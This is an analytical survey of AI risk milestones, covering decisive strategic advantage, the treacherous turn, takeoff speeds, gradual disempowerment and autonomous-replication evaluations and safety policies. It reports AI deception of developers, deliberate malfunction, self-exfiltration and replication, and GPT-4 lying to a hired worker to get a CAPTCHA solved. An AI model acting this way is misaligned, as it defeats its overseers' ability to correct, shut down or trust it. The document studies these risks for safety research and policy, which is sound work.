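On Bostrom's growth curve, the crossover can come long before a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose that two projects follow the curve, with the rival six months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, its AI is only about 1.3 times as able as the rival's, so a warning given then would come while the projects were nearly equal. A year later the leader's AI is 2.3 times as able, and just before the eighteenth month, when it has improved a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as able.

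Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader would therefore struggle to pull far ahead until its AI produced most of its own improvement. Bostrom agreed with Hanson that rivals narrow a lead by copying, but thought that followers who fell too far behind might no longer understand what they were trying to copy. A project run by an AI might also leak less, because an AI has "no disgruntled employees" for competitors to poach or bribe.

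Bostrom looked at earlier races for important technologies to estimate how big a lead might be. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, but gaps have shrunk as knowledge has spread more quickly. He concluded that lags in strategically significant projects are typically a few months to a few years.

### A six-month lead at two speeds

Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, a lead within the range Bostrom considers typical. Suppose also that its AI's ability doubles ten times at a steady rate during takeoff, multiplying it by 1,024, and that the rival follows the same path six months later.

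If the takeoff lasts one week, the leader's AI doubles in ability about every 17 hours and finishes while the rival is still 25 weeks away from starting. During those 25 weeks, the leader has an AI about a thousand times as able as any other, and could make sure that the rival never starts.

If the takeoff lasts five years, ability doubles every six months and the leader is always one doubling ahead. When the leader finishes, its rival has an AI half as able and will catch up in another six months. Several rivals at that level, working together and backed by governments with nuclear weapons, could probably resist, although nobody knows how large a gap domination requires. By Bostrom's definition, five years is a moderate takeoff, which he thought might or might not leave one project alone in front.

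The table gives the ratio between the leader's ability and the rival's at the moment when the leader finishes, for other leads and speeds.

| Length of takeoff | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 32 | About 1,000 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 2 | 16 |
| 20 years | 1.03 | 1.2 | 2 |

The leader's AI has the same abilities in all twelve cases, so a tester would get the same results each time. Yet in some cases its owner could perhaps take over the world, while in others the owner would barely be ahead. Testing abilities alone therefore can't show whether an AI has reached this danger point. The tester would also need to know how close the rivals were, including any working in secret, and how quickly everyone was progressing.

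The defences of the rest of the world affect whether a technology gives a decisive strategic advantage, as they do for any danger point. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

### The treacherous turn

Even someone who knew the lead and the speed might not be able to tell from an AI's behaviour that it had gained the advantage. In what Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, strikes "without warning or provocation" and forms a singleton that pursues its own goals. An AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well while people can still shut it down, and the smarter it is, the better it will understand this.

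Developers would see each new version make fewer mistakes and be more helpful than the last. They might reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, and this could be true for years and then stop being true. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and it passes a thousand tests. If a hostile AI would fail one test in a thousand on average, the chance that this one is hostile falls to about 4%. But the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the AI passes, if a hostile AI would never fail one.

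A company's records should show the crossover approaching, because AI systems would be doing more and more of the research. A decisive strategic advantage, however, might leave no trace until somebody used it. The AI might also be the only one to know it had the advantage, or might wrongly believe it did and strike too soon. A failed attempt would be a valuable warning, but nobody can rely on getting one.

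Bostrom thought an AI could deceive its makers without trying to protect itself. If it expected them to replace it with another AI that had similar goals, it might accept being switched off. It might even malfunction deliberately, in a way that made engineers think they had learned something important, so that they would trust the next system more. Nor would the AI have to plan a betrayal from the start. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal was to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this would be to do good work, but the AI might become intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

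Some readers who once found Bostrom's argument convincing now think that language models count against it. These models have fairly general abilities and do much of what people ask, and their cooperation does not look like a plan to gain strength. The readers have a point about these models, since an AI can't bide its time unless it can plan over long periods, and training seems to have produced broad abilities without such a plan. But Bostrom's claim was about AIs that can work out when they would win. Good behaviour from a weaker AI is consistent with both his account and the view that the AI is harmless, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

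A treacherous turn is most dangerous when a single AI is far ahead. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, also of Oxford, argued that a slow takeoff would be more likely to leave the world with many powers, partly because companies would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. Such a world would be less affected by one AI's treachery. They did not think it was clearly better overall, but thought it would probably stay closer to the existing balance of power in the short term, giving people more time to make the future safe.

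### An advantage from a slow takeoff

In August 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. For the sake of argument, he accepted a view he attributed to Paul Christiano, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people expected leading projects to stay roughly level in that case, as the great powers had during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

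Kokotajlo argued from military history that a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world during the industrial era could have conquered it. New kinds of warship repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete within a decade or so. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep one by hoarding its discoveries. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

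Christiano objected that the leading project would need chips, energy and other goods from the rest of the economy. A company that refused to sell its technology would have less money to buy these, so rivals that traded would move faster. Kokotajlo answered that companies could live on investors' money for years, but he later accepted that this would be harder in a fast-growing economy, where a company that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with its rivals.

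Kokotajlo then found a mistake that he thought all his critics had missed, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 important ideas a year. A project three years ahead then has 300 ideas that nobody else has. If progress becomes ten times faster, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year, and those 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. His argument required a three-year lead at this faster pace, which is 3,000 ideas. The project would have to increase its stock of private ideas tenfold while everyone else was also speeding up.

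Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies only on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of new ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks greatly. In the worked example above, the rival always stayed six months behind, so the example overstates the leader's advantage in a long takeoff where most research is public.

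Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong, but he still thought a slow takeoff could be dangerous. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive strategic advantage. He also doubted that the corporation would have to fight anyone, since it could use its technology for lobbying and activism to gain control of the US government, perhaps after its own AIs had taken control of the corporation. He had meanwhile come to focus less on decisive advantages than on points of no return, which the world might pass with no single winner.

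In the 2014 reading group, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change was not rapid. The remaining disagreement was about how concentrated AI research would be and how well a company could keep secrets, neither of which is an ability that testers can find in a model.

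### Catastrophe without domination

An AI could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. For example, it could destroy human civilisation in an attack that also destroyed the computers it ran on, leaving it unable to dominate anything afterwards. The EA Forum entry similarly says that domination may be "a much higher bar" than destruction, because domination may require security against every existing or future attack.

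Some writers on AI risk have therefore proposed a lower bar, a *major strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. They define a catastrophe as serious damage on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. This bar and Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk are both too low to mark the danger point, but world domination is too high.

The AI might not need broad intelligence. A participant in Grace's discussion of takeoff speed imagined a military AI that protected itself by connecting a huge bomb to a tripwire, which would require little beyond existing kinds of weapons and triggers. Such an AI could be far below the human baseline at most things, so the danger could begin before the takeoff Bostrom described.

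Someone who thinks domination is the right milestone could reply that an AI with goals of its own would rarely want to die, because it could then no longer pursue them. It would wait until it could win safely, and by then it would have a decisive strategic advantage. This may be a good reason to expect an AI to avoid suicidal attacks, but it depends on the AI planning well and judging its chances correctly. It also does not cover an AI whose goals would be served by the destruction itself, or one that attacks early because it expects its makers to replace it with an AI that has different goals.

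## Transformative AI and the point of no return, 2016 to 2022

Bostrom's milestone required a judgement about whether one project could dominate all the others. Holden Karnofsky, who was choosing causes for Open Philanthropy to fund, asked more broadly how much AI might matter and how soon. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

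### A milestone defined by its effects

Karnofsky chose those two revolutions because he thought they had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI could meet in any of three ways. The first was to be able to do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change. The second was to be able to do, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of all wages. The third was to be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that became advanced enough to drive the change directly.

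An AI could count as transformative while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky imagined one that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution had. It might be useless at everything else. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described scholars adopting the term "transformative AI" and pointed out that older terms, such as "human-level AI", implied that people should mainly worry about systems with human-like or very general abilities.

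The definition also left out most of what earlier writers had assumed. The AI did not have to improve itself or become superintelligent, and its owner did not have to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Thousands of competing firms could together transform the economy.

Karnofsky's post was about how important AI might be, and he left its risks for later. But a technology that could change the world as much as industrialization did could presumably also do enormous harm, so people who worried about AI began to ask when it would arrive.

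Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would find at least 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated this as at least 10% by 2036. He gave little weight to surveys of researchers because he thought most people answered them without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three young AI researchers he knew well, including Dario Amodei, and warned that they were not a representative sample.

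### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra wrote a report, usually called "biological anchors", that gave people a step-by-step way to forecast transformative AI. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She also estimated how much computation developers could afford in each future year. The forecast date was the first year they could afford enough to train the model.

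Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in less than three. Software could meet this definition while it was still in a laboratory and growth was still 3%. Her forecast was about when the software would exist, and growth might not speed up until later.

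Her central estimate was that developers in 2036 could afford a training run of about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Under one set of her assumptions, there was only about a 30% chance that even ten times as much would be enough, so her central dates were later than 2036. Those dates are now mainly of historical interest because they depended on 2020 guesses about chip prices and company budgets.

### Christiano's four-year test

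Transformative AI could arrive suddenly or over many years, which affects how much warning people would get. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

"Slow" is relative here, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, much faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a worse version of something, and he thought a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as much effect. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, some company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the economy, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. The most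 dangerous systems would then arrive in a world already changing rapidly and probably alarmed about it.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* pointed out that steady progress in AI might still fail this test. Suppose AI starts as a thousandth of the economy and its output grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows 3%.

| Year | Output from AI | All other output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
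| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 103 | 103.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 106.1 | 108.6 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 109.3 | 121.8 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 112.6 | 175.1 |
| 5 | 312.5 | 115.9 | 428.4 |

The total grows by only 75% over four years, then more than doubles in the fifth. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, though AI output grew at the same rate throughout. If AI output had tripled each year instead, the takeoff would have counted as slow. In both cases the total looks almost normal for the first two years, so an observer could not tell from ordinary growth figures which kind was coming.

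### Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2021 discussion of Christiano's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea that there would be any economic warning signs. He expected growth to stay close to its usual rate until the world ended abruptly.

He accepted that a slightly weaker AI would come before a very powerful one, but he denied that it would have nearly as much effect. Chimpanzees, he argued, have most of what human brains have but far less than a tenth of the human influence on the planet. An AI that could hide almost all of its plans from its makers would have a reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide all of them would have a reason to strike, so a small difference in ability would lead to completely different results. The time between the two might also be very short, and he noted that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical.

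Yudkowsky also thought that laws and institutions would keep useful AI out of the economy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he seriously thinks that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay approving the cars but a hostile AI doesn't need approval.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers do select for it, he argued, so they should find ways to profit from abilities long before those abilities are complete. Yudkowsky replied that this was a reason AI might differ from evolution, but not evidence that it would. He maintained that human evolution still showed that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once.

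Their disagreement depends on whether a half-developed dangerous ability is worth much to a customer. Half-developed programming ability probably is, because a program that does half the work saves money. This is less clear for an ability such as deceiving the AI's developers, which nobody would pay for and which might be worth little until it was nearly perfect.

### What failure looks like

Christiano did not think gradual change would be safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two ways people could lose control without any one AI suddenly overpowering everyone.

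In the story he called "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true. Trial and error works well on measurable goals, and AI would allow far more of it. Police departments would learn to suppress complaints, and advisers would become good at making investors feel influential. For a while people would notice these problems and choose better measures, but in time the system would become too complicated to correct.

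Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the changes were bad. A country that tried to stop would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

In the other story, "going out with a bang", some AIs come to seek influence for its own sake. Training would not remove them, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would behave well while that helped them gain influence, but there would be many of them, spread through companies, police forces and armies. They would turn on people only when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano expected the failure to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few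 systems misbehaved and the disruption led others to do the same.

Small failures might come first and serve as warnings. But he added that if people were good at fixing the small ones, they might never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to make them change course.

The "bang" story does have a danger point, the stage when society could no longer recover from such a failure. It depends on how much people rely on automated systems and whether they could manage without them, so two countries using the same AI could be on opposite sides of it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people would have no alternative, the AIs could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose reversing it.

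### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky gave a different argument that danger could begin below superintelligence, based on the number of AIs. In a 2021 series of posts, he had argued that AI able to do most of what people do to advance science and technology could arrive this century, an idea that went back to the first part of his 2016 definition. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in June 2022, he asked what would happen if such AIs tried to defeat humanity, meaning to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He concluded that AIs no cleverer than people could do it if there were enough of them.

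His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it. He took figures from the optimistic end of Cotra's report, for an AI developed around 2036 that could do roughly any intellectual task a person could do at a computer. Training it would take about 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years

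The developer could therefore use the computers that trained the model to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid engineer or trader.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, as Cotra's central estimate assumed, the computers used for training could run only about 30 million copies. Karnofsky wrote that her central assumptions would still give a higher number than his, because her central estimate of the computing power needed for training was also higher.

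Amodei used the same reasoning in a more recent estimate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Every million copies would do the work of 10 million to 100 million people. He noted that waiting for physical processes, such as experiments and deliveries, might slow them down.

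Karnofsky expected the number of AIs to grow. They could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each computer, which would give them still more researchers. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that the population grows and no individual AI has to become much cleverer.

Karnofsky accepted that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off their computers, but he thought the AIs could get around this by recruiting human allies to rent servers, or by faking the records of the company that ran them. He also argued that spreading AIs across many rival companies and governments would not stop them from winning if they cooperated with each other against people.

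The argument's weakest part is its assumption that the AIs would cooperate, which Karnofsky made deliberately and promised to discuss later. Three hundred million AIs that work for different people and want different things would not act as one force, so the danger depends on the size of the largest group that would act together. Copies of one model might well form such a group, since they would share whatever goals training had given them, but his arithmetic does not show that they would want to attack. He established that a population of AIs could be strong enough to cause a catastrophe, but he did not establish how likely that was.

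### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Cotra's definition and Christiano's test both used economic growth as their measure. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that growth was only loosely connected to what people should care about. He cared about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their power to make AI less dangerous. He expected this to happen gradually and thought it might come years before any AI built weapons or attacked anyone.

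AI may need different abilities to accelerate the world economy than to cause a point of no return, and the two effects follow their causes after different delays. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who expected the two to arrive together had to explain why the abilities and the delays should match.

Economic growth from AI probably requires systems cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers, and building factories and winning customers from established firms takes years. Gaining political power might take only one very capable AI that advised a party's leaders, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with harmful goals would not need to take power itself if it could persuade the authorities that their safety measures had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would already believe this, and the critics were then, in Kokotajlo's description, "a tiny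 group of researchers and weirdos".

Other routes involved no scheming AI. AI-generated persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer solve safety problems together. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI secret, so its effects never appeared in the growth figures. Or someone might use a new technology to destroy civilisation before anyone had used it to make the world richer.

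Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and he thought it was already fairly clear whose culture would dominate the world. Yet the growth of world output did not really accelerate until around 1850. He argued that if AI was to be like the industrial revolution, something like the conquests might come first.

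The example shows that power can shift before growth accelerates, but not how often. Kokotajlo warned against relying on it, and said the point of no return could easily come before faster growth, though he was not confident that it would. In discussion with Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because he thought companies could bring AI products to market much faster than earlier technologies and would have months or years to profit from each version before a much better one replaced it.

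Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return. A takeoff would be slow to the extent that smaller failures had given warning, many different AIs and projects existed, people were worried about the risk, and the world was already changing in strange ways. People would need these conditions to respond well, but they are harder to measure than output, and choosing which period to examine requires knowing roughly when the point of no return will come.

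### Gradual disempowerment

Kokotajlo still wrote about a point that the world would pass, even if slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the "whimper" into an argument that a catastrophe needs no sharp point. They argued that people could permanently lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI trying to seize power.

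On this account, economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't work without people. About 60% of US output has gone to paying workers for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, these systems would no longer need people, and much of the reason to look after them would disappear.

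This could happen without anyone intending harm. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose to one that didn't, and a country that relied on human officials and soldiers would worry about a rival that had replaced its own with AI. Remedies might also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would stay fed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

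Kulveit and colleagues distinguished between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more. The researchers called the permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if nobody became poorer.

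The best evidence for the argument is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil revenue and so has less need of its citizens' taxes and consent. Such governments do tend to be less accountable. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. Defenders of the argument could reply that Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. Every government in the historical record has needed people in this way, so history can't show what would happen if that need disappeared. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much weight one gives to a mechanism that nobody has seen operate in full.

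The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, found that this account and several similar ones assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people were still essential to a tenth of important jobs, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

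This account makes it hard to say where the danger point is. A catastrophe could become possible when AI is good enough to replace most workers, though people could still pass laws to prevent it. It would become unavoidable later, perhaps over decades, and the people living through it might be prosperous and see nothing that needed stopping.

### An outcome that no model test can detect

A company that has just trained a model would have trouble telling whether it is transformative. One part of Karnofsky's 2016 definition covers AI that could develop a technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving a historic change, and only historians could confirm that credit. For the part about jobs, the company could try its model on the tasks of many occupations, but it would need results for most of the world's work, along with the cost of each task. To apply Cotra's definition,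 it would have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if everyone who could profit from the model used it.

Statistics about the world are no better for this purpose. Growth figures come out months late and combine the effects of every model in use, and if Kokotajlo is right, they might not change until after the point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking gradual disempowerment by measuring AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make. A country could use those figures to see how dependent on AI it had become, but a developer could not decide from them whether to release a particular model.

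Transformative AI was a useful milestone for people deciding whether AI deserved money and attention, because they needed only a rough idea of how large the change would be and when it would come. It was not much help in writing a safety policy, which has to tell a company what to do when a particular model produces a particular result. Christiano's and Karnofsky's accounts did not help much with this either, because the danger they describe depends on how many AIs are running, whether they cooperate and who relies on them.

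Karnofsky did consider one case in which the danger depends mainly on what a single AI can do. In this case, people are cautious and run only a few human-level AIs, leaving most of the world's computers to other work. He quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that could break into enough servers to copy itself, earn money and rent more computers could build up a large population of copies without anybody's permission. Karnofsky concluded that in such a world people should worry about any AI able to find enough security holes to get free, and a developer can test for that ability before releasing a model.

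## Autonomous replication, 2023 to 2025

Karnofsky's lone AI, which breaks into servers to build up a population of copies, resembles the autonomous replication that AI testers began to study in 2023. Early writers on the subject used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), where *adaptation* means that the AI changes its methods when circumstances change, for example when somebody tries to shut it down.

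### Why escape would matter

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can correct almost any mistake it notices. It can retrain the model, limit who uses it or delete the weights, but all of these require control of the computers that hold the model. If a copy is running on a server it rented under a false name, retraining or deleting the original does not affect that copy. The company could ask the server's owner to shut the copy down, but it would have to find the server first, and other copies might be running elsewhere. If the copies pay their own bills, nobody can stop them by cutting off their funding.

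If a model copied itself beyond its developer's control, a fault in its goals that the developer could have fixed would remain in every copy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its policy on catastrophic risks, warned that "controlling the model would be very difficult" if it could survive on its own or steal its own weights. It added that such a model might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. The danger in this argument is losing the chance to correct a mistake, so the AI need not be smarter than people or do any harm at first.

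How fast the copies would multiply depends on their earnings and costs, and on how quickly people found them and shut them down. Suppose that a copy costs $50 a day to run, earns $70 a day and needs $200 to set up another copy. It can then make one new copy every ten days. If people shut down each copy after 20 days, it leaves two successors, and a single copy has about 1,000 descendants in the tenth generation. If they shut each one down after five days, it has saved only $100 and leaves no successor, so the population dies out. The number grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average. Hosting companies that check their customers' identities and banks that catch fraud would both lower that average, so whether a given model can replicate might depend on how careful these companies are.

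Earning the money may be harder than it sounds. If the developer sells access to the same model for little more than it costs to run, an escaped copy doing honest work can't charge much more, and its $20 daily profit shrinks towards zero. It might turn to fraud or stolen computers, which would give victims and the police a reason to look for it. People who worry about replication could answer that some humans live off online fraud for years, and that a population of copies needs only a small surplus to grow.

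Software can also be very hard to remove without being catastrophic. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, spread to millions of machines, and security teams were still finding it years later. It could not plan or earn money, and it remained a nuisance. Companies such as Meta have published the weights of capable models and can't withdraw them either. An escaped AI is dangerous only if it can do harm after escaping, and a copy whose weights never changed would face defenders whose AI improved every year.

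This counts against treating replication alone as the danger point. Replication is a stronger candidate if the escaped AI could also improve itself, or if it could already cause a catastrophe and only its developer's controls were preventing one.

### Tests on GPT-4 and its successors

Replication appealed to people writing safety policies because developers could test for it directly, unlike a decisive strategic advantage or transformative AI. Testers can check whether a model sets up a working copy of itself on a server. They can also try individual steps of the process on models that are far from able to complete all of it.

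A model that reliably fails a necessary step can't replicate, however good it is at the others. Finding such a failure is an easy way for a developer to gain reassurance, provided that testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance and that the model can't get around the step, for example by having a person do it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the parent organisation of ARC Evals, ran an early trial on GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI described the trial in its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. ARC gave GPT-4 a way to run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. It then tested whether the resulting program, starting with a server and a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies and make itself harder to stop. ARC found the versions it tried ineffective at this, though they could do some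 of the steps. In one episode, GPT-4 claimed to have trouble seeing and got a worker on an online job site to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

ARC called these experiments preliminary. It could not train the model further on the tasks, and it did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released. They were therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was a long way from replicating, but poor evidence about how close the next model would be.

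In December 2023 Megan Kinniment and colleagues published a more systematic trial, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents, each a language model with tools for taking actions, and gave them 12 tasks relevant to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models unless developers also tested those models partway through training.

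The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a larger set of tests in 2025. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of its developer's systems, copying the model onto other computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. They wrote 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, and tried them on five leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks.

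These scores are more generous than they may sound, because they measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%, so a model could get that score on a task that it fails about 14 times out of 15. The measure makes sense for steps that an AI can easily repeat, such as renting a server, because one success is enough. It is less suitable when failure has consequences, as with a bank's identity check, where the bank may block the AI's account after a failed attempt.

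The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in the remaining areas or had human help. That help could come early, because one person willing to pass an identity check would remove an obstacle that the models could not reliably overcome. A test of the model alone would not show the effect of such help.

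AISI later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' success rates on tests of some abilities needed for replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that because the tests were simplified and controlled, passing them did not mean the models could replicate under real conditions.

High success rates on individual steps can also overstate a model's chance of completing the whole task. If a model succeeds 60% of the time at each of four necessary steps and gets one try at each, it completes all four only about 13% of the time. The copy then has to keep running, and one with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake each day has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 days. But surviving copies can make others, so a low success rate does not rule out a growing population.

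The testers in all these trials told the models what to do, so the trials measured ability and did not show how often a model would try to escape unasked. They also covered only models from 2025 and earlier. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the reassuring conclusion Black and colleagues reached may no longer hold.

### Three companies and a summit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each included autonomous replication in a safety policy between September 2023 and May 2024, but they set very different thresholds for it.

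Anthropic set the lowest threshold, which was passing half of its precursor tasks. The company planned to choose tasks that would each take a human expert, though not a world-class one, about two to eight hours, and it listed five examples as placeholders. In a later evaluation it used five tasks and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A model had to pass three of the five to reach the 50% threshold.

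The table shows how sensitive this alarm was, assuming that the tasks were equally hard and that the attempts were independent.

| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance of passing a given task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 3% | 26% | 12% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that failed nine attempts in ten would probably trigger the warning. Such an early warning was useful because it left time to prepare, but it also meant that a model far from able to replicate could force Anthropic to adopt a new level of safeguards.

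People who followed the policy closely disagreed about whether the score was the threshold or only a sign that the threshold might be near. Anthropic staff sometimes called such a score a "yellow line", past which they could no longer rule out that the model had reached the "red line" in the policy. The company had replaced the five placeholder tasks without amending the policy, and it admitted that the policy was ambiguous about whether it could do so.

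OpenAI placed replication at the top of its scale. Under the heading "model autonomy", it rated a model medium if it could reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or completing a paid freelance job. A model was critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, steal its own weights under the security then in use, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI allowed itself to release models that scored medium, which could include a model with several of the abilities Anthropic was watching for. It would stop developing a model only if the model remained critical after OpenAI applied its safeguards.

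OpenAI called its estimates of these levels speculative. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the framework existed but thought that the critical thresholds and the high threshold for autonomy were set too high. The objection is especially serious for replication. If people can't control a model once it can survive on its own, a rule to stop at that stage may come too late. OpenAI planned to forecast how each risk would develop to give itself time to prepare, but this protects people only if the forecasts are good.

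In May 2024, the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced "Autonomy level 1" for models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to run and sustain more copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google treated this mainly as a danger of misuse. It expected that people with bad intentions could use such a model to cause harm in many ways and would not be held back by a shortage of computers. It left protection against AI that acts against people on its own initiative for a later version. OpenAI had also mentioned misuse, but it called replication critical because people might lose control of the model itself.

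Google also had not decided what would happen at Autonomy level 1. It described several levels each of security and of protection for models in use, and planned to match these to its thresholds once it understood the risks better. It would run its tests each time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model. It aimed to have the whole system working by early 2025.

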